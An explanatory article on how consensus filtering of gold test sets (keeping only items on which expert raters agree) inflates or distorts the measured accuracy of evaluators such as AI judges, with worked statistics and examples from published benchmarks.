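# Consensus Filtering of the Test Sets Used to Validate Evaluators

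## What consensus filtering is and why it is done

Consensus filtering is a way of choosing questions for a test. Several experts answer each candidate question separately, and the test's builder keeps the question only if their answers agree closely enough. One use is in building tests for evaluators, which are people or AI systems that judge the quality, correctness or safety of someone else's work. Content moderators are evaluators, and so are AI judges, the language models that grade other models' output. Before relying on an evaluator, an organisation will usually score it on a gold set, a collection of items with accepted answers. If the gold set holds only questions on which the experts agreed, the score shows how the evaluator handles clear cases, but not how it handles the unclear ones it will also meet in use.

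### From collected answers to a reported score

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and wants an AI judge to catch bad answers before they go out. To test the judge, the company takes 100 of the chatbot's answers and asks a panel of three pharmacists to mark each one "acceptable" or "unacceptable" without conferring. All three give the same mark on 70 answers, which are called the agreed items. They split two to one on the other 30, which are called the contested items, whether someone misclicked or the pharmacists really disagree about dosage.

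Each item now needs one accepted answer. The usual choice is the majority label, the answer that most of the panel gave (for ratings on a scale, often the median). With three people and two options a majority always exists, so the company could test the judge on all 100 items. Instead it requires unanimity and drops the 30 items on which the panel disagreed. The judge marks the remaining 70 answers and matches the panel on 63 of them, so the company reports an accuracy of 90%.

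If the company had kept the contested items, the judge would have matched the majority label on only 18 of the 30. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and are not an estimate of the real effect. The steps before filtering are normal practice, though. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as collecting several human ratings per item, pooling them into a single gold label, and counting how often the AI judge reproduces it.

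### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that people who guess will also match some of the time, and will match very often if one answer is much more common than the other. Chance-corrected agreement discounts those matches. The best-known version for two raters, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

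so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two of the pharmacists give the same mark on 80 of the 100 answers, and each marks 60 answers acceptable. If they assigned marks at random in those proportions, they would both choose "acceptable" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the answers and "unacceptable" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a total of 52% agreement. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. If they still match on 80 answers but each marks 90 acceptable, random marking would produce 82% agreement, and kappa falls to −0.11. This low value is justified because all 80 matches are on acceptable answers, so the pharmacists never agree on which answers are unacceptable.

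Careful validations of AI judges therefore report both percentage agreement and kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, six annotators checked an AI judge's verdicts on 90 model responses, with 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise against reporting percentage agreement alone and warn that the popular verbal grades for kappa ("moderate", "substantial") have no theoretical foundation. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from chance, serves a similar purpose to kappa and can also handle larger panels, missing answers and rating scales.

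With more than two raters, "agreement" needs a definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) lists three: all raters agree, a majority agrees, or agreement is averaged over all pairs of raters. For the invented panel, these definitions give 70%, 100% and 80% agreement, respectively.

All of these describe a whole set of items, but filtering requires a figure for each item. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the percentage of raters whose answer matches the item's majority or median label. A unanimous item scores 100%, and an item that splits raters two to one scores 67%. If a builder removes every item below 100%, the panel's agreement on the remaining items is perfect by construction, so it is no longer evidence of anything. A published kappa therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the builder computed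 it before or after filtering.

### The usual rules

Unanimity is the strictest and simplest rule. *PAC Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI models grasp the physical preconditions of robot actions, kept a label only if every assigned annotator agreed, and released the disagreements separately. US law also requires unanimity in one field. Laboratory staff who examine gynaecological slides must enrol in an approved proficiency test, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* from CMS, the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid. For the slides in that test, the Code of Federal Regulations requires 100% consensus among at least three certified pathologists.

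A supermajority rule allows a little disagreement among annotators. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts such as envy, used four annotators to label short texts. It kept a text if all four agreed, or if three agreed and the fourth had flagged it as borderline. The rationale is that the majority label would stand even if the fourth annotator changed their mind.

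When raters give scores instead of categories, the builder can set a maximum spread. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) removed explanations whose quality scores had a standard deviation above 1.25. This rule would keep an explanation scored 3, 4 and 5 but remove one scored 1, 3 and 5.

Finally, a builder can remove items that people judge to be ambiguous, regardless of how the votes split. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents handle risk, reviewers gave final labels to 243 of 251 sampled items, including 67 that had only a majority and 11 that were tied. They dropped the other eight, four because the scenario contained no clear user request and four because more than one label was defensible. A unanimity rule would also have removed the 78 majority-only and tied items.

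The panel can also be made up of models. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of false claims in model output, kept a sample only if two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, agreed on every claim in it. Human annotators then checked a portion, and they agreed with each other more after filtering (a kappa of 0.922) than before (0.797). Since humans had not done the filtering, this rise is evidence that the rule removed items people find unclear. The rule also tended to remove longer samples, presumably because a longer text gives two annotators more chances to differ. Removed samples averaged 5.30 claims, compared with 4.26 for those kept. A filter can therefore change the make-up of a test set in ways its builder did not intend.

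### Adjudicating, repairing or keeping the item

Creators of published datasets more often settle a contested label by majority vote than drop the item. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They found filtering by agreement in 29 papers, about 9% of those with manual annotation, and majority voting in 68. Few of these datasets were built to test evaluators, and the counts depend on what each paper discloses. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) later audited 1,603 language-processing papers and found that they often don't report how disagreements were handled, especially when people rate the output of models.

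Adjudication settles a disagreement between annotators by discussion or by bringing in a further expert. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), two annotators labelled each comment, a senior validator decided the disagreements, and the hardest went to a small panel. The team also recorded the two original labels, so anyone can find the contested items later. An adjudicated set may still have been filtered. Kunilovskaya and colleagues adjudicated every label in their gold set, but they had first excluded papers if a third annotator could not resolve how many annotation tasks the paper contained, or if at least two annotators counted more than three tasks. This left 41 of the 61 papers.

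A builder can also repair the item or its instructions. Klie and colleagues prefer improving the guidelines to filtering, and recommend finding out why raters disagreed before removing anything. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) followed roughly that order. It used about 50 pilot samples to find gaps in the guidelines, revised them, and then had five annotators label each sample. The remaining disagreements were kept in the data.

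Keeping the item with its majority label takes the least work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested an AI grader of flattering answers on all 299 of its examples, although the three annotators still split on 28 of them after discussion. Requiring unanimity would have changed that test only slightly. In *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark on the intentions of online shoppers, three annotators split on 9,170 of the 14,000 questions in one task, so requiring unanimity would have removed almost two thirds of them.

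### Why builders filter

Raters often split because of a mistake, such as a rater misreading the instructions or an item lacking a necessary fact. Wrong labels are common even in well-known test sets. Klie and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 6.1% for the test part of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection for recognising names in text, and 23.9% for TACRED, a collection on relations between people, places and organisations. When a label is wrong, a correct answer is scored as an error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a study of ten widely used datasets, warned that such errors can lead practitioners to the wrong conclusion about which model is best. Dropping the items on which raters split is an easy way to remove many of these errors, but it does not remove mistakes that the whole panel shares.

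Another reason for filtering is fairness to the person taking the test. A laboratory worker whose job depends on a test of twenty slides has a strong claim not to lose marks on a slide that three pathologists could not agree about. AI developers reason in the same way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and says that an agent should not fail because of an unclear specification. However, it recommends refining an unclear task, whereas consensus filtering would remove it.

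Beigman Klebanov and Beigman made the most principled case for filtering in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009). They divide items into easy ones, on which annotators agree, and hard ones, on which annotators in effect choose labels at random. The correct label of a hard item "cannot be determined under the current theory", so scoring an algorithm on it measures luck. They therefore recommend testing only on agreed items, and returning hard items to the test once theory has improved enough to settle their labels. They state that their aim is to measure performance on the easy items.

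They note a limit to their argument. It concerns linguistic categories, which they contrast with medical conditions, where a true answer presumably exists even for the hardest case to diagnose. An evaluator may face either kind of item. If the pharmacists disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, there may be no fact for the AI judge to get wrong. But whether two drugs interact is a matter of fact, and an interaction could affect the patient however the pharmacists voted.

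Clear items also make failures easy to interpret. When the AI judge misses 7 of the 70 agreed items, the developers can examine those seven and expect each to show a fault in the judge. Its 12 misses on contested items are harder to interpret. There are only two possible marks, so whenever the judge disagrees with the majority, it gives the same mark as the dissenting pharmacist, who may have been right.

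### Inflated relative to what?

None of this makes the reported 90% false. It is the correct answer to a narrow question, and the trouble starts when a reader takes it for the answer to a wider one. At least four different figures go by the name of accuracy:

| Accuracy on | Invented AI judge |
|---|---|
| retained items | 63 of 70, or 90% |
| all items collected | 81 of 100, or 81% |
| contested items | 18 of 30, or 60% |
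| the case mix met in use | 75%, if half the cases are contested |

Case mix means the proportions of agreed and contested items, either in a test or in use. If c is the share of contested cases in use, the judge's accuracy in use is (1 − c) × 90% + c × 60%, provided it does as well on each kind of case as it did in the test. This share may differ from the 30% in the company's sample. It could be far higher if a simple keyword rule already handles the easy answers and only the doubtful ones reach the judge.

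Some published validations report these figures separately. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, reports its AI judge's overall agreement with a human expert and its agreement with two humans on the items where they agreed with each other. The second figure was between 84% and 96% on most of the coding questions, but 44.9% on one question with four possible answers, so an item that humans agree on can still be hard for a machine.

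Filtering inflates the score of the company's judge by 9 points compared with its score on the whole collection, by 15 points compared with its score in actual use, and by 30 points compared with its score on the contested items. A company that deleted the 30 split answers cannot calculate any of these differences.

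## What probability theory says filtering does to a score

### The mixture formula

An evaluator's accuracy on a whole collection is the average of its accuracies on the parts, weighted by the size of each part. Suppose a builder sorts the items into groups by how far the panel agreed. If group k holds a share sₖ of the items, and the evaluator matches the accepted answer on a fraction Aₖ of them, then

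overall accuracy = s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + … + sₙAₙ

For the invented AI judge that checks answers about medicines, this gives 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. Dropping the contested items replaces this overall figure with the accuracy on agreed items alone. Subtracting one from the other gives the size of the change:

inflation = share dropped × (accuracy on agreed items − accuracy on contested items)

For the judge, filtering adds 0.3 × 30, or 9 points. With the same 30-point gap, a filter that removed 5% of the items would add 1.5 points. One that removed 65.5%, as requiring unanimity would have done in the most divided task of *SessionIntentBench*, would add almost 20. Filtering does not raise the score of an evaluator that does equally well on the items kept and the items removed.

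Filtering can also lower a score. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rescored G-Eval, a method in which a language model rates summaries on a five-point scale, and counted only exact matches with the experts' majority label. On coherence, G-Eval matched 16.5% of the labels when all three experts agreed and 29.1% when only two did. Its accuracy on the whole collection works out at about 25%, so keeping only the unanimous items would have lowered its score by almost 9 points. One likely reason is that the model rarely gives top marks. In one example, all three experts gave a 5, while the model's repeated ratings were 3s and 4s. On consistency, another criterion, the experts were unanimous on 84% of the summaries, and filtering would have raised the score by less than one point.

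### A gap without any difference in difficulty

An evaluator can do better on agreed items than on others even when all items are equally hard, so the gap doesn't by itself show that agreed items are easier.

Imagine a large population of experts and a set of yes/no questions. On every question, 70% of the population would give one answer and 30% the other. Three experts, drawn at random, label each question independently. The evaluator always gives the answer that 70% of the population would give, so by the population's standard it never makes a mistake. In 1,000 questions, the panel's votes should come out like this:

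| Panel members giving the population's majority answer | Chance | Questions | Evaluator matches the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7³ | 343 | yes |
| 2 | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 441 | yes |
| 1 | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² | 189 | no |
| 0 | 0.3³ | 27 | no |

The panel is unanimous on 343 + 27 = 370 questions, or 37%. The evaluator scores 343 on those, or 92.7%. It scores 441 on the 630 split questions, or 70%, and 784 on the full set of 1,000, or 78.4%. Keeping only the unanimous questions therefore inflates its score by 14.3 points.

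The whole of this gap comes from luck in the labels. Three experts sometimes happen to include two or three from the minority, and then the majority label is the opposite of what most experts think. This happens on 30% of the split questions but only 7.3% of the unanimous ones, because it takes three minority experts in a row to produce a unanimous wrong label. The filter keeps the questions on which the draw of experts went well. (The same luck biases any comparison between an AI judge and the human raters whose own disagreement selected the items, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, warn.)

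Real sets of items surely vary in difficulty, but vote counts from a small panel may not show by how much. In that divided task of *SessionIntentBench*, three annotators were unanimous on 34.5% of the questions. We would expect about the same rate if every question split the population 68 to 32, or if 13% of the questions were perfectly clear and annotators tossed a coin on the other 87%. Three votes on a yes/no question can only be unanimous or two to one, so the vote splits give no further evidence for choosing between these explanations.

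*PADMÉ* (2026), a method for producing data to test evaluators of AI agents, passed 150 pairs through a series of filter judges, and three human annotators rated their confidence on each pair from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Filtering raised the humans' agreement but only moved their mean confidence from 1.49 to 1.51, so the filter was evidently not removing the pairs that people found hardest. Agreement was still higher when annotators were confident, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the rest. Luck therefore does not explain all disagreement, but an agreement filter does not necessarily sort items by difficulty.

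### How panel size changes the filter

"Unanimous" means something different for each size of panel. If a share p of the population would give one answer, a panel of n people is unanimous with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that an item passes the filter is then:

| Raters | Population split 50–50 | Split 70–30 | Split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 37% | 85.8% |
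| 5 | 6.3% | 17% | 77.4% |

When two raters must agree, more than half of the 70–30 items pass. Requiring five raters to agree unanimously removes most of these items, but it also removes almost a quarter of the items on which 95% of experts would agree. A supermajority rule, such as four out of five, would keep most of the clear items but let more contested ones through.

Panel size also affects the score. The evaluator that always gives the population's majority answer scores 84.5% on unanimous 70–30 items with a two-member panel, 92.7% with three members, and 98.6% with five. Two companies could test the same evaluator on the same questions under the same unanimity rule and report scores 14 points apart because one used more raters.

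Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use their starker model, in which the labels of hard items are coin tosses, to estimate how many hard items remain after filtering. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree on 100. Two coin tosses match half the time, so about 100 more hard items are probably among the 900 on which the annotators agree. With 95% confidence, no more than 13.8% of the agreed items are hard. A third annotator would lower that limit to 7.7%. Two annotators could reach a limit of 5% only if they disagreed on no more than 33 of the 1,000 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

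Under their model, a kappa computed on the whole set can also be misleading. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, which many researchers would consider too low to use the data at all. Yet at least 95% of the 660 agreed items would be clean, because five annotators guessing at random would rarely all choose the same label.

### The coin-toss model

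The always-right evaluator above is a useful extreme, but a builder will often want to know what score to expect from an ordinary expert. Elangovan and colleagues derive one from three assumptions:

1. The accepted answer is the majority label from people trained to do the task.
2. A further expert gives the majority label with probability p, which is the share of the panel that gave it. If three of five doctors report a finding, a sixth doctor will report it with probability 0.6.
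3. The label on one item has no influence on the label on another.

Labelling an item is then like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, where heads means matching the majority label. Score a match as 1 and a miss as 0, and the expected score on one item is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Averaging over N items with the same p leaves this unchanged, so

expected accuracy = p

The expert's accuracy should equal the panel's agreement rate. The score on a single item has variance p(1 − p), and because the items are independent their variances add up, which gives the average over N items a standard error of

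SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

On 100 items with 60% agreement, an expert should therefore score 60%, give or take about 5 points. The chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1.6 in 100,000. With 90% agreement, that chance rises to 99%. Small tests are much less informative. On 10 items with 60% agreement, an expert has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right, and someone who guesses has a 5% chance.

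When agreement varies across the set, the mixture formula still applies, with agreement rates in place of measured accuracies. Expected accuracy is the average of the agreement rates, weighted by the number of items at each rate. For the 100 answers about medicines, a fourth pharmacist should score 100% on the 70 agreed answers and 67% on the 30 contested ones, or 90% overall. Filtering out the contested answers would therefore inflate even a competent human's score by 10 points.

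Accuracy is not very informative when one of the answers is rare, so many medical tests use F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of positive items that the evaluator finds). Let m be the share of items whose majority label is positive. The expert can then expect mNp correct positives, mN(1 − p) missed positives and (1 − m)N(1 − p) false alarms. F1 equals twice the correct positives, divided by twice the correct positives plus the misses and false alarms. The Ns cancel, leaving

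F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With 90% agreement, F1 is 0.90 if 50% of the items are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. These figures are ratios of expected counts, which are close to the expected F1 when the set is large.

This matters for filtering because experts may agree more readily that a condition is absent than that it is present. Suppose half of the contested items are positive but only 1% of the agreed items are, and an expert's accuracy is 60% on the contested items and 90% on the agreed ones. The expert's F1 is then 0.60 on the contested items and 0.15 on the agreed ones. Whether filtering makes the expert look better therefore depends on which measure the builder reports.

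### Testing the assumptions

The coin-toss model depends mostly on its second assumption, that a further expert will follow the panel's split. One problem is that a small panel gives a poor estimate of p. Suppose the population splits 70–30 on every question in a set. Where the panel is unanimous, the model would set p = 1 and predict that a fourth expert will score 100%. But the fourth expert still gives the population's majority answer only 70% of the time, and would match the unanimous labels on only 67% of those questions. Where the panel splits 2–1, the model predicts 67%, but the correct figure is 58%. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the observed share is an approximation that improves with more opinions per item, and assume that it is close enough.

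In practice it can be. Their predictions came close to the scores that three radiologists from outside the panel got on chest X-rays, which could not have happened if every image had been equally contested. The example with identical questions therefore illustrates what vote counts can hide, but it does not describe how radiologists disagree.

The larger problem is that an evaluator may not behave like one more expert. Elangovan and colleagues extend their result to "any classifier", writing that at 60% agreement the expected accuracy is 60% whether humans or machines do the classifying. An evaluator that always gives the population's majority answer is a counterexample. On the 70–30 questions, it scores 78.4% against a three-person panel, while another expert would score 61%. As the panel grows, the evaluator's score approaches 100%, but the expert's never exceeds 70%.

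Such an evaluator is plausible. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two annotators who labelled items as positive or negative with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. It then trained a simple statistical model on their labels and tested it on new items. The model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The annotators' choices were noisy, but the model had learned the tendency behind them and always gave the more likely label.

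The advantage grew when the two annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, because the model's compromise was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations of settings. In the eight where it fell behind, it lacked a feature that the annotators relied on, and in seven of those the simulation had also made its answers as noisy as theirs. Even without that feature, it came out ahead in 28 of 36 settings. Elangovan and colleagues reply that a lead of this size is unsurprising when agreement is low, even if it arises by chance. That may be fair for a single test of 100 items, but Richie and colleagues averaged over 100 simulations, and chance would almost never produce such a consistent difference.

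The first assumption, that the majority label is the accepted answer, restricts the model to questions settled by opinion. On a question of fact, such as whether two drugs interact, p measures how popular an answer is, not how likely it is to be correct. Adding an adjudicator does not solve this problem. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the adjudicator's label is one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

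Independence between items matters least of the three for the expected score, which remains p even if the items are related, but it does affect the standard error. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman expect hard items to come in clusters, because certain combinations of features tend to make items difficult. If 100 items at 60% agreement consist of 20 groups of five, and an expert gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error is 11 points instead of 5. A difference between two evaluators that looks convincing under the formula could easily be noise.

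### Why agreed items separate evaluators better

The coin-toss model gives the best theoretical argument for testing on items that experts agree on. If experts are evenly divided on a yes/no question, another expert has a 50% chance of matching whichever answer is accepted, and so does someone who guesses. A test made up of such questions can't distinguish the expert from the guesser, however many questions it has.

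Someone who guesses between two answers scores 50% on average at every level of agreement, so an expert's expected lead is the level of agreement minus 50%, or 10 points when agreement is 60% and 40 points when it is 90%. To make the expected lead equal to two standard errors of the difference, a builder would need about 196 items with 60% agreement, but only nine with 90%. If each label is expensive, this is a strong reason to spend the budget on clear cases.

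Contested items can also create differences between equally good evaluators. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider a gold set of 900 agreed items, of which 125 are really coin tosses, and two algorithms that do equally well on the easy items. By luck alone, one could get up to 35 more "correct" answers than the other, or 3.9% of the set. That figure comes from a cautious bound that holds for any distribution, and a normal approximation would put the limit nearer 16. If this much noise remains after an agreement filter, an unfiltered set would contain more. They recommend publishing an estimate of the noise with the gold set, so that readers can ignore differences too small to mean anything.

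The argument is decisive only when the experts really are evenly divided, and a two-to-one vote is weak evidence of that. On the split questions in the 70–30 example, the evaluator that gives the population's majority answer scores 70% and a guesser scores 50%, so these questions still separate the two quite well. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many items with unreliable labels are worth one item with a perfect label, and finds that the number can be "surprisingly low" at realistic error rates. Contested items almost always provide some information about an evaluator, though usually less than agreed items do.

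The argument also depends on evaluators differing on the agreed items. Suppose the labels are almost always right on agreed items but right only 70% of the time on contested ones. Two AI judges are correct on 98% and 96% of the agreed items, and on 85% and 65% of the contested ones. If the judges' errors are independent of the label errors, label noise shrinks the 20-point difference on contested items to 8 points, which is still four times the 2-point difference on agreed items. Clean labels are of limited use for comparing judges when every serious candidate gets the clean items right. Lehner (2014) raises a related concern in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, arguing that about the only way to increase agreement on complex problems is to "select simple, non-representative test cases".

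### What a low score on contested items means

When an evaluator fails to match the majority label on a contested item, either the evaluator or the label may be wrong. Lehner, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, gives a formula that separates the two for questions that have a single correct answer. Let a be the evaluator's true accuracy and g the probability that the accepted label is correct. With two possible answers, the evaluator matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so

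match rate = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − a)

which can be solved for the true accuracy:

a = (match rate + g − 1) / (2g − 1)

The AI judge in the medicines example matched the majority label on 60% of the contested items, but its true accuracy on them depends on how often those labels are correct. If the labels are correct 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 62.5%. If they are correct 70% of the time, it is 75%, and if they are correct 60% of the time, it is 100%.

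If g is 50%, the formula divides by zero. Every evaluator then matches half of the labels, however good it is, so the score contains no information about the evaluator's quality. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how to grade models' answers against reference answers, uses a correction to estimate accuracy against human labels from accuracy against machine-made ones. If the two sets of labels matched only half the time, the correction would similarly reduce every evaluator's estimated accuracy to that of a random guess. The labels matched on 97.5% of the samples checked, so the correction makes little difference there.

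Lehner does not assume that g is known. His method estimates the raters' accuracy from how often they agree, uses that estimate to calculate how likely each label is to be correct, and applies the formula separately to groups of items with similar probabilities. In simulations with 5,000 cases, five possible answers and three experts who were each right 60% of the time, his estimates clustered tightly around the true accuracy of the system being tested, even when the system was far better than the experts. Those experts agreed so little (kappa of about 0.25) that their labels would normally have been rejected.

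The weak point is the assumption that evaluators and raters make their mistakes independently. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which 10 out of 100 labels are wrong. A perfect evaluator disagrees with exactly those 10 and scores 90%. A second evaluator makes the same 10 mistakes as the raters and another 10 of its own, so it also scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%. Resnick, Kong and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume uncorrelated errors, since a machine may rely on different features from people or process them differently.

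*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy, but this holds only if shared errors are restricted in some way. The evaluator that shares the labels' mistakes breaks the bound because its measured accuracy is higher than its true accuracy. According to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, earlier work by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta found that random label mistakes tended to lower a classifier's measured accuracy, but that measured accuracy was often too high when an annotator overused one category and the classifier learned to do the same.

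Filtering leaves in the mistakes that a whole panel shares. If all three pharmacists learned the same outdated advice about a drug, an AI judge trained on the same textbooks will repeat it and be marked correct. Hiring more raters is not guaranteed to fix this. Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel will always give an evaluator the score it would get against the truth, and they construct a case in which a panel of three ranks two classifiers in the wrong order even though a single rater ranks them correctly.

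## How much is filtered out, and how often contested cases arise in use

By the mixture formula, a filtered test overstates an evaluator's accuracy in use when contested cases are rarer in the test than in use. If the evaluator scores 30 points lower on contested cases, a test that excludes them all overstates its accuracy by 3 points when 10% of real cases are contested, and by 12 points when 40% are. Builders of gold sets often publish enough information to calculate how much they removed. The share of contested cases in use is harder to estimate, and the best available figures come from annotators labelling realistic material rather than from evaluators in use.

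### Published drop rates

Researchers testing hate speech detectors filtered by consensus before AI judges became common. For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,901 short test cases, most of them from templates such as "I hate [group]", and five annotators labelled each one as hateful or not. A case stayed only if at least four of the five confirmed the intended label, and 22 cases failed. The team also removed every other case made from the same templates, to avoid covering hate against some groups less well than hate against others. This brought the total removed to 173 cases, or 4.4%.

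In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a similar test for hate expressed with emoji. Their three annotators disagreed about 289 of the 3,930 cases or flagged them as unrealistic. Before removing any cases, the researchers interviewed the annotators individually to find out whether the case or the annotator was at fault. They replaced 119 cases as ambiguous or unrealistic and kept the other 170. Automatically removing every case with a disagreement or flag would have discarded more than twice as many cases as the researchers did.

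These rates are low partly because the most disputed subjects never reached the annotators. Röttger and colleagues started from a list of 59 abilities that a detector might need, and tested 29. They left out abilities that depend on context, images or other languages, and those where their interviewees and earlier research disagreed about what counts as hateful. Humour, which moderators still have to judge, was excluded because of such disagreement ("it's a value judgment thing", as one interviewee put it). The 22 failures therefore measure disagreement about cases that the researchers had written to be clear. Both teams acknowledge this, and Kirk and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard.

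Careful task design can also keep the share of removed cases low. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) used four error criteria that annotators could apply objectively, and removed only 3.8% of its cases for subjectivity or for errors outside its scope.

Consensus filtering tends to remove more when annotators grade open-ended answers. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, asked 31 language models 90 questions, mainly about Korean culture, and had two people score each answer from 1 to 5. They averaged the two scores if they were within one point of each other and otherwise excluded the answer. The scores were that close in 83.85% of cases, so the rule removes about 16% of the answers. Some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness. When scores differed by more than two points, annotators had often read very quickly and given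 several answers the same score, or had spent over 1,000 seconds on one answer.

The highest drop rate comes from mathematics, where there is usually a correct answer. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a worked solution. Three annotators marked the first error they saw in each solution, and if they differed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions that never reached this agreement, about 30% of the total. One likely reason for the high rate is that annotators who agree a solution is wrong can still point to different steps. Harder problems usually needed more annotators, so the filter probably removed them more often than easy ones.

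*LSR-Ben* (2026) set the same kind of task on logic and science problems and discarded about 15% of items. After a disagreement, its annotators could see the rival answers and either accept them or argue against them. An item also needed only two matching answers out of three to be kept. Both differences should reduce the number of items discarded, but the problems differ too, so it's hard to say how much of the lower rate comes from the procedure.

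*Omni-Reward* (2025) tests reward models, which predict the response people would prefer. It first removed 23% of its samples because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific, then another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus on the better response. Both percentages seem to refer to the original pool, since they add up to the reported total of 38%. If so, annotators failed to agree on about a fifth of the samples they compared.

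In *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) applied one of the strictest rules, though to a test of knowledge rather than a test of evaluators. They collected 17,565 multiple-choice questions without answer keys from Pakistani school examinations. They kept a question only if two annotators chose the same answer and neither flagged it or marked it as unsure. They removed 1,611 questions for disagreement, 1,247 for flags, 243 for unsure answers and five because only one person had answered. Only about half of the final benchmark went through this filter, as the rest came from websites that published their own answers.

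| Test set | Rule for keeping an item | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 4 of 5 annotators confirm the label | 0.6%, or 4.4% with related cases |
| Kirk and colleagues | researchers review every split or flag | 3.0% (replaced) |
| Son and colleagues | two scores within one point | about 16% |
| *ProcessBench* | 3 of up to 5 annotators agree | about 30% |
| *Omni-Reward* | annotators reach consensus | 15%, plus 23% for poor criteria |
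| *LSR-Ben* | 2 of 3 agree after seeing rival answers | about 15% |
| Tabassum and colleagues | both annotators agree, with no flag or doubt | 9.2% for disagreement, 17.7% in all |

The strictness of the consensus rule and the size of the panel both affect how many contested items pass the filter, so these figures do not measure the same quantity.

### Selection that leaves no count

Builders also remove some contested items in ways that don't show up as a drop rate, commonly by requiring a clear margin. Son and colleagues made a second version of their test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, one that scored above 3 and one that scored 2 or less. Each score is the average of two whole numbers, so the better answer leads by at least 1.5 points, and the judge never has to choose between close answers such as a 3 and a 2.5.

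*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of texts to test whether models can predict people's tastes in creative writing. At least two of its three annotators had to prefer the same text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of these pairs, and reports that the two texts' scores also had to differ by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. A judge tested on the reused pairs is therefore tested only on cases that passed the first benchmark's filter.

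Converting rankings into pairs can also remove close calls. For *EditScore* (2025), a test of reward models for image editing, two annotators discussed each set of edited images until they agreed on a ranking, which could include ties. *EditScore* then paired only images with different ranks. If one of five images comes first, two tie for second and two tie for last, this method produces eight of the ten possible pairs and omits the two that the annotators found hardest to separate.

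*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human preferences between AI responses, removes annotations before it removes pairs. Three to five people compared each pair, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the three annotations that agreed most closely. It dropped the pair only if those three differed by more than 2 points in strength of preference. If five annotators gave +1, +1, +2, −2 and −2, where the sign shows which response they preferred, the rule would keep the three positive ratings. The pair would then look as if the annotators agreed on it, although two of the five strongly preferred the other response.

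People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them. Consistency was especially low where they had first called a response "slightly better", so the team tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" response. This is sensible, since one person's opinion is a poor gold label if it may change within the week, but it excludes all the close comparisons from the test.

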